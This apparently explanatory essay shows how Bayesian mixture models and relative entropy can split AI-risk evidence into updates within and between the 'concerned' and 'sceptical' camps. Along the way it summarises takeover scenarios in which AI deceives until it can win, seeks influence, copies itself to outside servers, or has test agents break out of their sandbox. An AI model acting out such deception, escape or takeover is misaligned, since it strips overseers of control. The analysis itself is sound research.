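# Mixture models of AI risk views: updating within a camp and between camps

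## Camps, sub-scenarios and weights

A mixture model of views on AI risk treats each broad position in the debate as a weighted set of more specific scenarios. Positions such as "AI will probably end in catastrophe" and "AI is a technology like others" are too broad to yield a forecast for next year. Someone who holds the first may picture an AI system that seizes power overnight or a long run of accidents that slowly get worse, and these scenarios lead to quite different expectations about the news. An event can therefore change which scenario looks best within a position, which position looks best, or both. The model allows a separate calculation for each change.

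Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse without recovery) at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses it is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of their probabilities: a hypothesis at 75% against a rival at 25% has odds of 3 to 1. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence observed. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of two likelihoods. Then:

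odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

A worked case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* concerns a home test for Covid-19. Among people with symptoms who have the disease, 94% test positive; among people with symptoms who don't have it, 2% do. A positive result therefore has a Bayes factor of 0.94/0.02 = 47 in favour of Covid. Suppose 5% of people in this person's situation have the disease. The odds start at 1 to 19, the test multiplies them by 47, and they end at 47 to 19, which is a probability of about 71%. Someone who starts at 50% ends at about 98% with the same test and the same Bayes factor. (It is easy to misread the 0.94 as the chance that the person is ill. It is the chance of a positive result if the person is ill.)

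Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only through the ratio of its probabilities under each. If the test came out positive for 0.94% of the ill and 0.02% of the healthy, a positive result would be rare in both groups but would still multiply the odds of illness by 47. An event that surprises everyone doesn't change the odds if it was equally improbable under both hypotheses.

### The likelihood of a camp

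The Covid case is easy because "this person is infected" fixes a probability for the test result, but broad positions don't fix probabilities in this way. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a coin. The hypothesis "it lands heads 70% of the time" fixes the probability of any run of tosses, but "it lands heads somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time" covers a range of possible coins, so the probability of the run is undefined without more information.

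The missing information is a set of weights. A *camp* is a broad position on AI risk. The *concerned camp* is the position that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, and the *sceptical camp* is the position that it is very unlikely. A *sub-scenario* is a more specific story within a camp, detailed enough to imply probabilities for observations. Its *weight* is its probability given that its camp is right, so the weights within a camp sum to 1. A camp is right if one of its sub-scenarios is true. The concerned camp can therefore be right even if no catastrophe happens, since a fairly likely event may not occur.

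Averaging the predictions of a camp's sub-scenarios by weight gives the camp's *mixture*. The *camp likelihood* is that average for the evidence that actually came in:

camp likelihood = (weight 1 × likelihood 1) + (weight 2 × likelihood 2) + …

Costa describes the same averaging for scientific theories in *Evidence and Elimination* (2025). The likelihood of a theory with adjustable parameters is the average of its likelihoods across all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value was before anyone fit it to the data. A theory that could have fit almost any data scores poorly on this measure, as does a camp that spreads its weight thinly over many incompatible futures.

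An example in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) shows how the weights affect the Bayes factor. Alice has a double-headed coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four. Bob has a fair coin. Someone tosses either one of Alice's coins or Bob's, and it lands heads. If Alice was equally likely to hand over either of her coins, the likelihood of "it was Alice's" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, against 0.5 for Bob, so the Bayes factor in favour of Alice is 1.75. If she always hands over the double-headed coin, the factor is 2, and if she always hands over the other, it is 1.5. When no weights are given, Halpern and Pucella propose keeping the whole range rather than guessing.

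The coin example also shows why it is a mistake to add up the support for a camp's sub-scenarios. If the three likelihoods (1, 3/4 and 1/2) are scaled to sum to 1, they become 4/9, 1/3 and 2/9, and Alice's two coins together get 7/9 of the support. If she had owned only the double-headed coin, she would have got 2/3. Owning a second coin that fits the evidence less well therefore strengthens her case, because adding rewards a camp for having more sub-scenarios. Averaging the likelihoods within each camp avoids this problem.

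*Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) instead assigns a composite hypothesis the likelihood of its best-fitting member. Nobody has to state any weights, but a camp gets full credit for an event even if only one marginal story fits it. This method also makes it impossible to combine evidence by multiplication, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose Alice's coin lands heads and then tails. The double-headed coin fits heads best (1) and the other coin fits tails best (1/4), so the product is 1/4. But neither coin gives heads-then-tails a probability above 3/16. Multiplication does work with a weighted average, provided that the weights are updated after each event. After the heads, the weight on the other coin drops from 1/2 to 3/7, so tails has probability 3/28, and 7/8 × 3/28 = 3/32, which is the average of 0 and 3/16.

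### A proposition and a group of people

So far we have treated a camp as a proposition that is either true or false. This suits the dispute over existential risk fairly well. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares opposing experts such as LeCun and Yampolskiy, finds that they disagree about causes and predictions, not about which outcomes would be desirable.

In ordinary speech "camp" often means a group of people, but people divide their credence among several sub-scenarios and even among camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptic" participants. At the end, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance. The median concerned participant gave it 20%, which leaves 80% on no such catastrophe. One participant on the sceptical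 side objected to the label, saying they were concerned about the risk but thought extinction by 2100 much less likely than some others did.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts points the same way. The respondents clustered around two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. (Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact share doesn't mean much.)

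Arguments go wrong when they confuse a camp's view with the forecast of a person who leans towards that camp. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that an event has a probability of 0.6 if the concerned camp is right and 0.3 if the sceptical camp is right. Anna has 70% of her credence on the concerned camp and Ben has 10%, so Anna's forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 and Ben's is 0.33. If the event happens, someone who treats these forecasts as the likelihoods of the two camps gets a ratio of about 1.5. The correct Bayes factor is 2, because each forecast averages over both camps. The same person may also wrongly conclude that the event refuted Ben. Both should double their odds on the concerned camp, which takes Anna from 70% to about 82% and Ben from 10% to about 18%, so Ben can reasonably remain a sceptic.

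The claim that "people in our camp saw this coming" is another version of the slide. In a fairly large group that tells many different stories, somebody usually did. Using this as an argument for the camp as a proposition applies the best-fitting-member rule to people instead of coins, and ignores how much weight the accurate story had.

### What a mixture needs

A mixture only works if its sub-scenarios exclude one another. If a concerned camp lists "AI misbehaviour gets steadily worse" and "criminals misuse AI", and both can happen in the same world, then that world counts twice. To avoid this, the camp can define each sub-scenario by something that rules out the others, such as which cause does the decisive damage. A sub-scenario should also be split if it covers versions that differ in observable ways. Under the rule in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry,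 variants of a theory count as distinct hypotheses whenever they differ in empirical import.

The list must also cover the whole camp. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, uses the term *complete class* for the set of mutually exclusive hypotheses in such an average. Nobody can write down every way in which AI might go badly or well, so the list should end with "none of the above". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the likelihood for such a catch-all hypothesis can almost never be calculated.

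A small remainder of unnamed stories adds only limited uncertainty to a camp's likelihood. The remainder's own likelihood is between 0 and 1, so with a weight of 0.1 it can add at most 0.1 to the total. If the named stories contribute 0.5, the camp's likelihood is between 0.5 and 0.6. That range is acceptable when the two camps' likelihoods are far apart, but when they are close it can leave unclear which camp the evidence favors.

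The camps also leave a gap between them, because a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% doesn't fit comfortably under either "fairly likely" or "very unlikely". The odds between the two camps are still meaningful when other positions are possible, but each camp's probability of being right will be too high if the calculation leaves those positions out.

Each sub-scenario has to be definite enough to reason from. The forum post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* criticizes calls to "update" on AI news mainly for lacking such definite hypotheses. Its test is whether a person can imagine a world where the hypothesis is true and work out what else would happen there. This is easy with a sick patient or a bent coin, so textbook examples hide the difficulty. It is hard with somebody else's theory of how AI development will go, and the post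 suggests that even the theory's proponents often can't do it. Someone who skips this step has little basis for the likelihoods they assign.

### When both camps own the same near-term story

Sub-scenarios in different camps can begin the same way and end differently. For example, a concerned person and a sceptic can both accept that over the next several years AI systems will misbehave in visible ways, engineers will catch and patch the failures, and business will go on. They can still disagree about whether the failures will eventually become too serious for engineers to patch.

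When two sub-scenarios from different camps share an opening, they give the same probabilities to everything observable during it. The Bayes factor between them is therefore 1, and evidence from those years cannot change their relative odds. Both can still gain probability relative to the other sub-scenarios in their own camps.

When two camps share a story's opening but disagree about its ending, an event that the opening makes likely can still change the odds between them. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 under the shared story and 0.1 under every other story in either camp. If both camps put a weight of 0.6 on the shared story, the event has a likelihood of 0.52 under each camp, and the odds don't change. If one camp put 0.6 on it and the other 0.3, the likelihoods are 0.52 and 0.31, and the odds shift toward the first camp by a factor of about 1.7. The shift happens because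 the first camp put more weight on the shared opening, and the event is still no evidence about which ending is true.

### An invented example

Real people's sub-scenarios are messier than any list of three, and few have numbers attached. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, this example uses invented weights and likelihoods. The event is that AI agents under test break out of their test environment and intrude on an outside company, and the harm is contained.

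| Camp | Sub-scenario | Weight | Likelihood of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Sudden takeover | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Concerned | Gradually worsening misbehaviour | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Concerned | Misuse or slow loss of control | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sceptical | Capabilities stall | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | Capable AI kept in hand by ordinary engineering | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sceptical | Alignment turns out easy | 0.1 | 0.1 |

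The likelihoods are meant to be believable. An AI system capable of a sudden takeover would have reason to behave well until it could win, so a clumsy, visible break-out would be unexpected in that scenario. Under gradual misbehaviour, such an incident is close to routine. Misuse and slow loss of control give little reason to expect either a break-out or its absence. If capabilities stall, agents probably never become good enough to break into anything. The ordinary engineering view is compatible with many accidents, because it assumes that people contain them. If alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) turns out to be easy, agents seldom try to break out.

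Gradual misbehaviour, with a likelihood of 0.8, and ordinary engineering, with a likelihood of 0.7, predict nearly the same near-term events but opposite long-term outcomes. The camps' other sub-scenarios differ a good deal, so each camp's overall likelihood depends on how its sub-scenarios are weighted. Depending on the weights, the concerned camp's likelihood could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the sceptical camp's anywhere between 0.05 and 0.7. The Bayes factor for the concerned camp over the sceptical camp could then be as low as 0.29, which is decent evidence for the sceptics, or as high as 16, which is strong evidence against them.

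## The sub-scenarios that each side of the AI risk debate holds

The invented example gave each camp three sub-scenarios with round weights, but the published debate is less tidy. Concerned writers have developed at least five scenarios, several of which overlap. Sceptical writers have produced fewer, partly because some of the best-known sceptics object to writing scenarios at all. Very few people on either side have published weights.

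### How catastrophe might come about

The best-known scenario among people concerned about AI risk is a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a misaligned AI system moving abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, possibly after a period of deception. Someone who holds this view should expect very fast gains in capability and, because of the deception, mostly reassuring behaviour until late on. People who think alignment is easy also expect reassuring behaviour, so good early test results do little to separate the two views.

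Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks failure will probably look different. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two linked problems. One is that machine learning helps people pursue what they can measure, such as reported crimes or company profits, much more than what they actually want, such as safety or useful products. For a while people notice the gap and correct the measures, but as AI systems take over more decisions, the corrections become too complicated for people to make. Christiano expects people to grow richer during this period and informed observers to disagree about whether things are going well. He doubts there will be a clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

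Christiano's other problem is AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, they reward the appearance of good behavior. He pictures the early years as a time of useful, innocuous-looking systems and an occasional startling failure, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. The collapse comes later, when many systems fail together during a war or some other shock.

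Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to alert them. Several years of minor, quickly fixed incidents would therefore fit his story as well as they fit the ordinary engineering view. He also says that if progress is fast enough, his expectations move back toward the sudden takeover. Someone who shares his outlook should shift weight between these stories as they learn how fast capabilities are improving, even if their overall concern stays the same.

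Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario without coordinated power-seeking. They attribute the fact that economies and governments serve people partly to voting and consumer choice, but put more stress on these institutions' need for human work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces human labour, workers lose their income and with it their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't.

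In the milder version of this story, growth is high in the early years and redistribution may even leave people better off, while labour's share of income falls toward zero. People and firms may also stop investing in human skills well before AI can do the work, because they expect that it eventually will. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from AI that displaces workers to people who cannot afford basic needs, and classes the risk as unintentional and spread over many systems.

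Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story feedback loops only make things worse and society drifts toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often resisted and redirected new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer: companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which weakens the opposition. Still, a disempowerment full of mass protest and reversals would look very different from a quiet one, so a careful list of sub-scenarios should separate them.

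In a misuse scenario, a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance with a new pathogen. This doesn't require a misaligned system, and one that follows orders perfectly is more dangerous in these hands. The near-term evidence would be AI-assisted attacks, or tests in which AI gives real help with weapons. Neither would be strong evidence about whether AI systems will turn on their developers.

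*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a dated scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 the company's AI speeds up its algorithmic research by 50%. By late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace of research and might be able to copy itself onto outside servers and survive there. A forum summary of *AI 2027* puts misaligned superintelligence at the end of 2027. Much of the scenario depends on what Lifland, in an interview with Lawfare, calls a superhuman coder, an AI system as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper.

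*AI 2027* is largely a dated route to sudden takeover, so listing it as a separate sub-scenario would be a mistake. It also includes a more hopeful ending, built on roughly the same premises, in which a slowdown occurs. The date matters less than the title suggests. *AI 2027* treats 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at nearly everything), but three of its writers had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By late 2025 their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with two of their main critics. An uneventful 2027 would count heavily against the dated version but only mildly against the broader story of AI that speeds up its own development. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts through 2026 as mostly extending existing trends,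 with the effects of AI-accelerated research becoming important in 2027. Accurate forecasts for 2026 would therefore mainly support the trend lines.

### How catastrophe might fail to come about

In the simplest sceptical scenario, capabilities stall well short of danger. Some respondents to Field's survey hold this view. One wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI. Another compared AI forecasts to extending Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) until transistors are smaller than physics allows. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on this statement and academics 2.40.

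The stall scenario implies that progress will flatten within a few years, so near-term events can count against it more easily than against the other sceptical scenarios. Even if current methods can't reach general AI, researchers may find others that can, in which case the stall would only have delayed the danger.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, and a later guide to the essay restates the argument. Their view does not require AI progress to stall, because several slow steps lie between a new capability and its effect on society: companies turn models into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and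 that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

They describe the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so that a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Someone who accepts slow diffusion but doubts the control argument could still expect a catastrophe, perhaps a later one. The view therefore belongs in the sceptical camp because of its argument about control. (Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptics", since they expect AI to have profound effects. They are sceptical here only in the sense that concerns catastrophe.)

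Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world in 2027 to look pretty much like 2025, because they expect people to be slow to use AI even as its capabilities improve. In the joint statement, they agree that AI may saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which they found strange, since they don't think a disappointing release is a reason to accept their thesis or a breakthrough a reason to doubt it. A breakthrough would make the sub-scenario in which capabilities stall less likely and leave the probability of theirs about the same.

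Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, make some claims that events could refute. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also accept, in Asterisk, that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and spreads within the next decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply.

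Another reason for optimism is alignment by default, the idea that ordinary training produces systems that do roughly what their developers intend. Christiano gives a decent argument for it in *What failure looks like*. Training changes successful systems in small steps, so a system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he worries that later, a little more influence-seeking could improve training performance as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. If alignment by default is right, misbehaviour should become rarer as systems improve.

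A related idea is that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 37% of Field's respondents agreed with it. One idea can be wrong without the other, since a system might develop goals that turn out to be good.

Neither group behind the joint statement relies on alignment by default. The *AI 2027* team agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, and that on the current trajectory AI will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. A sceptic who assigns most of their probability to alignment by default therefore disagrees with both *AI 2027* and its best-known alternative.

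The table below gives one development that would count against each story. Narayanan and Kapoor named the one for their own story. The others are inferences from the stories.

| Camp | Story | Development that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Sudden takeover, including *AI 2027* | AI does most AI research for years without a large speed-up |
| Concerned | Easily measured goals take over | AI makes many more decisions, and the measures still track what people want |
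| Concerned | Influence-seeking systems | Reliable detection methods find no influence-seeking in ever more capable systems |
| Concerned | Gradual disempowerment | AI does much of the work, and labour's share of income holds steady |
| Concerned | Misuse | Capable systems are available to anyone for years, and attacks do not become worse |
| Sceptical | Stalled capabilities | Systems keep improving on unfamiliar kinds of task |
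| Sceptical | Slow diffusion and control | Strong AGI arrives and spreads within the decade |
| Sceptical | Alignment by default | More capable systems deceive their developers more often |

### Surveys of how people spread their probability

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give a probability to each of several scenarios: a sudden takeover by a single system, the two parts of *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, misuse, and "other scenarios".

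The median answers for the named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individuals differed a good deal, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. If their answers summed to 100%, these respondents put at least 70% on the remaining three options.

Clarke and colleagues note that if the researchers they surveyed had split evenly into six factions, each certain of one option, the answers for each scenario would have been about 28 percentage points from the mean on average. The actual averages were between 9 and 18 points. The respondents disagreed about the weights, but most of them seemed to hold something like a mixture.

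The survey's percentages can't be used directly as weights for the concerned camp's sub-scenarios, because they are conditional on a catastrophe, and the camp can be right without one. If a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and attributes 15% of that to misuse, the probability of catastrophe through misuse is 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%. The misuse sub-scenario could deserve a larger weight, because it also covers worlds where serious misuse happens and humanity recovers.

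The answers are only rough weights, but they give an idea of how much the disagreement matters. For sudden takeover, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Suppose an invented event has a likelihood of 0.2 under sudden takeover and an average likelihood of 0.6 under the concerned camp's other stories. The camp likelihood is then 0.58 with a weight of 5% on sudden takeover, 0.52 with 20%, and 0.32 with 70%. So the choice of weights within the middle range changes little, and anyone who relies on one outlier's weights needs to say so.

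There are reasons not to rely on these numbers. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). In a reply to comments under the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, its authors acknowledge problems with the scenarios' mutual exclusivity and describe the results as only signposts. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up, so outsiders can't estimate likelihoods for the option with the highest median. The survey is also six years old, and 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their probability for sudden takeover since entering the field.

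More recent surveys cover other groups but ask different questions. Field's respondents rated their agreement with statements that included several reasons for not worrying. Of these respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave. Those who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to believe that people could turn it off. The percentages can't serve as weights because both statements can be true at once. But the responses suggest that sceptics often have more than one reason, and that a sceptic who stops expecting AI to remain a tool can still believe that people could turn it off.

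*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These probabilities add up to more than 180%, so they can't be the weights of a mixture, which must add up to 100%. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, a threshold far below extinction.

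*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on their overall probability of AI existential risk, before and after a conversation about it. Two people who both answered 10% might have had different scenarios in mind, in which case they should react differently to the same news.

The clearest published example of explicit weights concerns timelines, not risk. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report that estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She assigned weights to six "biological anchors", each a way of estimating the computation required. She gave 5% to the computation a human brain performs up to adulthood, 10% to the computation performed over the whole of evolution, 10% to an anchor based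 on the size of the human genome, and a total of 65% to three anchors based on neural networks of roughly brain-like scale. She gave the last 10% to the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

The weighted average, combined with forecasts of computing costs, spending and algorithms, gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. A critic could change one weight and see how far the date moved. The forecast doesn't include a probability of catastrophe, though, so two people could adopt all of Cotra's weights and still disagree about whether transformative AI would be wonderful or kill everyone.

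### Positions without weights

Many people in this debate have an argument but have never listed specific scenarios. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. His concern is that machine learning will routinely produce influence-seeking systems that people can't filter out, whatever happens after that. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that one could cut almost everything he was going to mention and some risk would be left. Someone who holds an argument like this may be more confident in the outcome than in any particular route to it. Turning the argument into a weighted list of scenarios means inventing detail that its author deliberately left out.

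AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, separates evidence for specific scenarios from general evidence for existential risk. Its general evidence includes a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. A person who trusts that survey has a reason to become more concerned, but not to shift weight between misuse and takeover.

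On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the guide to *AI as Normal Technology* that writing scenarios makes sense only within the worldview they reject. They offer a causal account of how technology affects society, which they describe as much as a prescription as a prediction. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. This doesn't fit well with a model in which a camp usually keeps its overall view after contrary evidence by shifting probability from one scenario to another.

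This objection is right about psychology. Christiano and Narayanan don't carry tables of weights in their heads, and the low confidence in the 2021 survey suggests that many specialists would make up their numbers on the spot if asked. The mixture is better understood as a way to work out what a position implies about an event, and it can be more or less detailed.

A position with no list of scenarios can still have a likelihood. Its holder has to say how probable the event would be if the argument were right, but not which path would produce it. For example, Christiano's argument about influence-seeking would become less likely on every path if researchers had methods that reliably detected influence-seeking and found none in more and more capable systems. The between-camp update can be calculated in such a case, but the argument has no scenario weights to update.

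When a position has distinct sub-scenarios but no weights for them, it is sensible to try the whole range of plausible weights, as Halpern and Pucella do with Alice's coins. If the event favours the same camp across that range, nobody needs to settle the weights. Otherwise, which camp it favours depends on a judgement that the position's holders haven't made.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position can be partly treated this way. They separate the economic argument from the safety argument, and they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team expects this to happen within 2 to 10 years and to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do. Both groups therefore agree that recursive self-improvement would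 make the thesis less likely to be right, but neither has said by how much.

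## How one piece of evidence moves weight within a camp and between camps

People agree more easily that an event would count against a position than on how much it would count. Given weights and likelihoods, Bayes' rule determines the amount. The rule updates the weights within each camp and the odds between camps, and both calculations use the camp likelihood.

### The two update formulas

A sub-scenario's overall probability is its camp's probability times its weight within the camp. In the invented example, gradually worsening misbehaviour has half the concerned camp's weight and the camps start at even odds, so its overall probability starts at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each sub-scenario's overall probability by the likelihood of the evidence under that sub-scenario, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

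Before the rescaling, the results for one camp add up to the camp's probability times its camp likelihood. Dividing a single sub-scenario's result by that total gives its new weight. The camp's own probability cancels, which leaves the within-camp update:

new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ camp likelihood

Dividing the concerned camp's total by the sceptical camp's total gives the between-camp update:

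new odds = old odds × (concerned camp likelihood ÷ sceptical camp likelihood)

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor between the camps.

*Bayesian evidence and predictivity of the inflationary paradigm* (Gubitosi, Lagos and colleagues, 2015) applies the same scheme to cosmology with an extra layer. It uses one set of data to assess the parameters of a model, the models within a paradigm, and whole paradigms. The number that makes the probabilities sum to 1 at one level is the likelihood at the next level up. Likewise, the camp likelihood makes the probabilities within a camp sum to 1 and is the likelihood used to update between camps.

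Call the event in the invented example, a contained intrusion by AI agents under test, the break-out. The formulas give:

| Camp | Sub-scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | Weight × likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Sudden takeover | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Concerned | Gradually worsening misbehaviour | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Concerned | Misuse or slow loss of control | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
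| Sceptical | Capabilities stall | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | Capable AI kept in hand by ordinary engineering | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Sceptical | Alignment turns out easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The products add up to a likelihood of 0.54 for the concerned camp and 0.38 for the sceptical camp. The Bayes factor is 0.54/0.38 = 1.42, so even odds become 59 to 41 in favour of the concerned camp.

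The event favours the concerned camp only slightly, and most of the weight moves within the sceptical camp. The stall story falls from 40% of that camp's weight to 5%, and ordinary engineering takes nearly all the rest. A sceptic who updates this way remains a sceptic, but now relies almost entirely on people's ability to contain AI, and little on the idea that AI will never be capable enough to cause trouble.

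A sub-scenario can lose overall weight even when its camp gains weight. Misuse or slow loss of control drops from 20% to 15% of the concerned camp's weight, and from 10% to about 9% overall. Its overall weight falls because the break-out was less likely under it than under the mixture of all six sub-scenarios, which gave the break-out a probability of 0.46.

The new weights don't depend on anybody's starting odds between the camps. Anna, who had 70% of her credence on the concerned camp, and Ben, who had 10%, would end with identical weights if they began with identical ones. Their credences in the concerned camp would go to about 77% and 14%. (None of this settles whether a catastrophe has become more likely, which depends on how each sub-scenario ends.)

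### Splitting the total change

To ask whether the evidence moved more probability inside the camps or between them, we need a common scale. *Relative entropy* is the usual measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved:

relative entropy = sum over all hypotheses of: new probability × log₂(new probability ÷ old probability)

Relative entropy is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, describe it as the expected information gained by someone who held the old probabilities and learns that the new ones are correct. It is zero if the probabilities did not change and positive otherwise.

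The measure splits neatly because of how the overall probabilities factor. Each is a camp probability times a weight, so the logarithm of its change is the logarithm of the camp's change plus the logarithm of the weight's change. Averaging this over the new probabilities gives:

total change = between-camp change + (new probability of the concerned camp × change in its weights) + (new probability of the sceptical camp × change in its weights)

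Each "change" here is a relative entropy. Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, calls the general form of this equation the chain rule.

For the break-out, starting from even odds:

- The shift from 50:50 to 59:41 is 0.022 bits.
- The change in the concerned camp's weights is 0.197 bits, and the change in the sceptical camp's weights is 0.607 bits.
- The average within-camp change is 0.587 × 0.197 + 0.413 × 0.607 = 0.366 bits.

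The total is 0.388 bits, of which about 94% is within camps. The within-camp average has to use the new camp probabilities, 0.587 and 0.413. With the old ones, 0.5 and 0.5, that average would be 0.402 bits and the parts would no longer add up to the total.

Leinster proves that any measure that satisfies the chain rule and three mild conditions must be relative entropy times a constant. The conditions are that the order of the hypotheses doesn't matter, that two identical sets of probabilities score zero, and a technical requirement that rules out wildly irregular functions. Multiplying by a constant only changes the units, so it doesn't affect the 94%.

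Leinster discusses a family of related measures, the q-logarithmic relative entropies, whose chain rule differs slightly in how it weights the within-camp terms. With q set to 2, a common choice, the within-camp share for the break-out is 93%, so the figure doesn't depend much on the exact measure.

But the percentage exaggerates the contrast, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of a small shift. The 9-percentage-point shift between the camps counts as 0.022 bits, and an 18-point shift would have counted as about 0.09. Measured in percentage points, the break-out moved 9 points between the camps, 24 within the concerned camp and 42 within the sceptical camp. Movement within the camps is still larger, but by a factor of 3 to 5 rather than 17.

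The between-camp change is easy to confuse with the *weight of evidence*, which is also measured in bits. The weight of evidence, which Costa traces to the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so for the break-out it is log₂(1.42) = 0.51 bits. It measures how strongly the event favours one camp over the other, and it is the same for everybody who accepts the likelihoods. The between-camp change of 0.022 bits measures how far a particular person's odds moved, so it also depends on that person's starting odds.

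### What to expect before the event

So far we have updated on an event that already happened. We can also calculate in advance how much we should expect to learn by watching for one. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with proposing, in 1956, that scientists choose the experiment with the largest expected gain in information. This expected gain equals the *mutual information* between what we observe and what we want to learn about, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

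The chain rule carries over to the expected case:

information about the sub-scenario = information about the camp + information about the sub-scenario given the camp

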